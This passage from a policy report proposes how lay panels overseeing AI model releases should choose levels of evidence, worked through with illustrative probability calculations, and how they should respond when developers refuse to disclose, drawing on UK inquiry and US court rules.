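Organisers could choose a tier by asking five questions about the decision:

1. Does it turn on values or facts? If members disagree only about how much risk to accept, more test data won't settle it. If they disagree about what a model can do, someone independent has to examine the evidence.
2. Could hidden material change it? The independent checker can answer this from the members' written lists of facts that would change their minds. Material that contains none of those facts can stay hidden.
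3. Is the intermediary independent? If the developer chose the reviewer and can block the report, the panel should give a favourable report little more weight than a signed summary. It should then find another reviewer or inspect some of the evidence itself.
4. Can the panel reverse the decision? A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that it has published. A decision that nobody can undo calls for a higher tier.
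5. How much time is there? A developer can sign a summary in a day, whereas an outside review of a safety case has taken months.

A sudden danger may cause irreversible harm yet leave no time for a review. The panel or the officials acting for it should then choose the option they can undo, usually a temporary halt, and get better evidence before making it permanent or lifting it.

The matching in the table below is this report's own, based on the court rules, experiments and disclosure failures described in earlier sections. No court, regulator or developer has adopted it.

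| Decision | What it turns on | Minimum tier | When to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Mostly values | Aggregated results, with their ranges and breakdowns | A reviewer's report, if the developer claims on secret evidence that nobody could meet a proposed limit |
| Approving a release | Facts and values | An independent reviewer's report, read with the redacted safety case | Direct inspection of a sample, if the reviewer's independence is in doubt; a second reviewer, if the developer will publish the weights |
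| Judging conduct after an incident | What people knew and did, then values | Direct inspection of messages, logs and decisions, without hazardous details | Questioning the people who wrote them |
| Settling a dispute between developer and reviewer | Whatever they disagree about | Direct inspection, if they disagree about what a record contains; a second reviewer, if they disagree about the science | Both, if the answer would change the vote |
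| Acting in an emergency | Time | An attested summary, for a temporary halt only | A reviewer's report before anyone lifts the halt |

Only reviews of conduct always require panel members to inspect the evidence directly. The important records are often messages and minutes in ordinary language, and reading them for signs of carelessness or concealment is the sort of work juries do. The panel may also be judging the regulator or the outside reviewer, in which case the usual intermediary has a stake in the outcome. Reviewers can still help by finding relevant records among millions, as long as panel members can ask for others.

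A lay panel doesn't need to inspect the evidence directly to decide on a release, because the difficult questions are usually scientific and a small random sample would probably miss a rare danger.

In a dispute, the tier depends on what the two sides disagree about. If the reviewer says the model offered further help at the end of the twelfth answer and the developer says it gave a warning, panel members can settle that by reading a cleaned version of the answer. If the two sides disagree about whether a novice could carry out the step, a second biologist's opinion would help more. If they agree that the answer saves a novice two weeks but disagree about whether that is tolerable, the panel already has what it needs to decide.

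In an emergency, a developer's signed admission that its safeguards have failed is enough to start a halt, but lifting the halt should require more than the developer's signed assurance that everything is fine. The halt should expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, so that officials can't extend it indefinitely without showing anyone the evidence.

### When a higher tier changes the vote

A signed summary may be too weak to support a release, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose approving an unsafe model does society 100 units of harm and holding back a safe one does 5. The panel should set these values, because they express how bad it thinks each mistake would be. If *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, approving it does 100*p* units of harm on average and holding it back does 5(1 − *p*). Approval does less harm on average when 100*p* is less than 5(1 − *p*),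 which means *p* must be below 5/105, or about 4.8%.

Suppose the panel initially thinks the model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe. A developer's signer attests "safe" for 98% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, perhaps because the signer doesn't know about some of the problems. An independent reviewer says "safe" for 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

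| | Attested summary | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models called "safe" | 98% of 900 = 882 | 95% of 900 = 855 |
| Unsafe models called "safe" | 50% of 100 = 50 | 20% of 100 = 20 |
| Chance that a model called "safe" is unsafe | 50 / 932 = 5.4% | 20 / 875 = 2.3% |
| Vote, with a limit of 4.8% | Hold back | Approve |

The signer's assurance lowers the panel's estimate from 10% to 5.4%, which isn't enough. The reviewer wrongly flags more safe models than the signer does but lets far fewer unsafe ones through.

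On the same numbers, following the signer across the 1,000 models would lead to a total loss of 5,090 units, which is worse than the 4,500 from ignoring the signer and holding back every model. Following the reviewer would reduce the loss to 2,225, which is 2,275 less than holding back every model. The panel should therefore ask for a review if its expense and any harm from the delay total less than about 2.3 units per model.

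Whether the tier matters depends on where the panel starts.

| Starting chance that the model is unsafe | After the signer's "safe" | After the reviewer's "safe" | Effect of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% | None. The panel should approve even if either of them gives a warning |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.1% | The panel approves after either "safe", but the reviewer catches more unsafe models |
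| 10% | 5.4% | 2.3% | The reviewer's "safe" justifies approval and the signer's doesn't |
| 30% | 17.9% | 8.3% | None. The panel should hold the model back whatever either of them says |

With these numbers, neither tier can affect the vote if the starting chance is below about 0.2% or above about 19%. Between roughly 9% and 19%, the panel can approve only after seeing the reviewer's report. In the 30% case, a more reliable review could still change the result, or the developer could make the model safer and apply again.

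The report's value also depends on the reviewer's independence. If there is more than about a 29% chance that this reviewer would say "safe" whatever the evidence, the panel should hold the model back. Panel members can reduce that doubt by comparing some of the reviewer's descriptions with the original evidence, which is the main use of direct inspection in a release decision.

These results depend on the losses the panel assigns to each outcome. If approving an unsafe model counted as a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the limit would fall to about 0.5%, and a "safe" verdict from the reviewer would no longer justify approval. The inputs are also guesses, so the panel might want a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for one and that developers often leave it out. If the panel halved its limit to 2.4%, the reviewer's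 2.3% would only just pass, and the panel might reasonably ask for more evidence before voting.

### How a panel asks for more

British public inquiries have a useful procedure for getting documents from a reluctant holder. In April 2023, the chair of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, the retired judge Heather Hallett, ordered the Cabinet Office to hand over unredacted WhatsApp messages, diaries and 24 notebooks, most of them from the former prime minister Boris Johnson. The Cabinet Office had two weeks to produce some of the material and about a month for the rest. It asked her to withdraw the order, saying the documents included "unambiguously irrelevant" material, and she refused.

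The High Court's *Cabinet Office v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry* (2023) records the chair's reasons for requiring unredacted documents. She objected that the government's approach would have given the holder of the documents the final say on what mattered. She had also compared redacted and unredacted copies. Some passages that the Cabinet Office first called irrelevant were about how the police had enforced Covid rules at protests after the murder of Sarah Everard, and both sides came to agree that they were relevant. Nothing suggests that officials had acted in bad faith, but they may not have known what the inquiry would find important. A developer sorting documents for a panel would have the same difficulty.

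The government lost its court challenge. According to the High Court's *Judgment Summary* (2023), an inquiry may "fish" by making informed but speculative requests, and an order can be valid even if it brings in some irrelevant documents. The holder can still argue to the chair, who decides the matter, that producing a particular document would be unreasonable. The chair must by law consider the public interest in getting the information and its likely importance. Documents that the holder could withhold in an ordinary lawsuit, such as confidential legal advice, stay protected.

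California's civil grand juries need 12 votes out of 19 to authorise an investigation. That threshold is sensible for choosing a subject, but on a lay panel it would let members who were satisfied with a summary stop others from checking it. Any tenth of a panel's members should be able to request a higher tier, as long as they name the claim they doubt and the fact that would change their minds.

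The panel shouldn't rule on the developer's objections, even though inquiry chairs rule on objections to their own orders. Members would be judging their own request, often without being able to tell whether the material was dangerous. A retired judge with a security adviser could instead read the material in private and choose the least risky way to answer the request. For the twelfth answer, that might mean giving everyone a cleaned version and two members the original. Either side could then appeal to a court.

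Disputes need deadlines because they can outlast the panel. The Covid inquiry's order was dated 28 April, and the judgment came ten weeks later, on 6 July. A panel could give the developer three days to object, the judge five days to rule and the developer 14 days to produce the material. In a release decision, the vote can wait, since the delay mostly hurts the developer seeking approval. After an incident, delay may suit the developer, so the panel should go ahead without the material and decide what to conclude from its absence.

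### What follows a refusal

A person who ignores an inquiry's order without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to 51 weeks in England and Wales, and the chair can ask the High Court to enforce the order. A panel could have similar powers, but prosecutions are slow, and the panel still has to make its decision in the meantime. Court rules suggest three faster responses.

The mildest response is to disregard the claim. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 37. Failure to Make Disclosures or to Cooperate in Discovery; Sanctions*, which resembles the rule for ordinary federal lawsuits, a party usually can't use information it failed to disclose when required, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless. An evasive or incomplete answer to a request counts as no answer. A panel setting a risk limit could apply the same principle. If a developer says its secret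 tests show the limit is impossible to meet but won't let a reviewer see them, the panel can set the limit as if the developer had never made the claim. The NeurIPS proposal's rule limiting what hidden evidence may support rests on the same idea.

Disregarding a claim doesn't help if the developer is hiding a bad result, so the panel should withhold approval of a release. Withholding approval puts pressure on a developer that wants to launch, and the panel doesn't have to guess what the hidden material contains. The rule similarly lets a judge pause a case until a party obeys an order.

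Withholding approval gives the panel no leverage when the model is already on the market or the panel is judging past conduct. Without a finding against it, the developer would keep whatever it already had. The panel may therefore need to draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence was unfavourable to whoever withheld it. When a party disobeys an order, the U.S. Court of International Trade can go further and treat disputed facts as proven.

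US trade law treats missing evidence differently from a refusal to cooperate. When officials investigate whether a foreign company is selling goods in the US at unfairly low prices, the company holds many of the records they need. Under the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, officials fill any gap with other available facts, whether or not the company is to blame. They may choose facts that count against the company only if it failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability". As far as practicable, they must check second-hand information against independent sources. According to the government's explanation of the law, quoted by the U.S. Court of International Trade, the purpose is to ensure that a company doesn't do better by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating.

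Part of this system is a poor model for a panel. *Striking a Balance Between Necessity and Fairness* (Updegraff, 2018) describes how the US Commerce Department fills the gap with information "adverse enough to deter noncooperation". The law also lets the department apply the highest available rate without showing that it reflects the company's commercial reality. An exaggerated duty costs the company money, but an exaggerated finding about an AI model would also mislead the public about the danger. A panel should therefore deter refusals with fines and keep its findings as accurate as it can.

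Developers have serious arguments against adverse inferences. A company may refuse to disclose material because it is dangerous, belongs to another firm or is protected by a foreign law, and none of these reasons makes the model less safe. A hostile panel could demand something the developer can't safely show, then treat the refusal as an admission. Staff might also stop writing frank messages about risks if they expected a panel to read them. The British government made a similar argument about ministers and officials in the Covid case, according to New Law Journal's *Inquiry chair decides relevance* (2023).

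Recent court practice gives developers some support. In the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a man suing police officers over his arrest asked the judge to tell the jury it could assume a missing taser video was bad for them. One officer said the video "had somehow been overwritten". The plaintiff's girlfriend testified that she heard another officer, holding a USB drive, say it showed everything the police did and nothing the plaintiff did. The trial judge refused the instruction because the evidence didn't show that anyone had meant to keep the video from the plaintiff, or clearly show that it had existed. The appeals court agreed. Before giving such an instruction about lost electronic evidence, a judge must find it more likely than not that the party who lost it intended to deprive its opponent of it. Carelessness isn't enough, because it doesn't logically suggest that the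 evidence was unfavourable to that party. *Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes the committee behind the rule, which wanted to keep milder remedies for careless losses and reserve the severest for intentional ones.

This protects a developer that has accidentally deleted its logs. It gives much less protection to one that still has the logs and refuses an order to show them, because the limit in *Hoffer* applies only to lost evidence. Judges have wider discretion when a party disobeys an order, though any order they impose in response must be just.

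A developer's refusal to share evidence is a stronger sign that its model is unsafe when developers of safe models rarely refuse. Suppose the reviewer's report has left a 2.3% chance that the model is unsafe, and the developer then refuses a request for more evidence. If developers refuse such requests 60% of the time when the model is unsafe and 20% when it is safe, the chance rises to 6.6%, which is above the panel's limit. If they refuse 50% of the time when it is safe, the chance rises only to 2.7%. Developers of safe models should refuse less often if they are offered a guarded room, a cleaned version or a single vetted reader, so turning down all three is much stronger evidence that the model is unsafe than refusing to email the file.

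The panel should therefore draw an adverse inference only if the judge has overruled the developer's objection and the developer still refuses despite having a safe way to comply. The inference should cover only the fact in question, and the panel should look for independent evidence of it. Suppose the invented model is already on the market, someone has used a partner's app to get dangerous biology advice, and the developer won't show which apps ran without safeguards. The panel could infer that this app had none, after asking the partner and testing the app. It couldn't infer from the refusal alone that the developer knew about the problem before the misuse.
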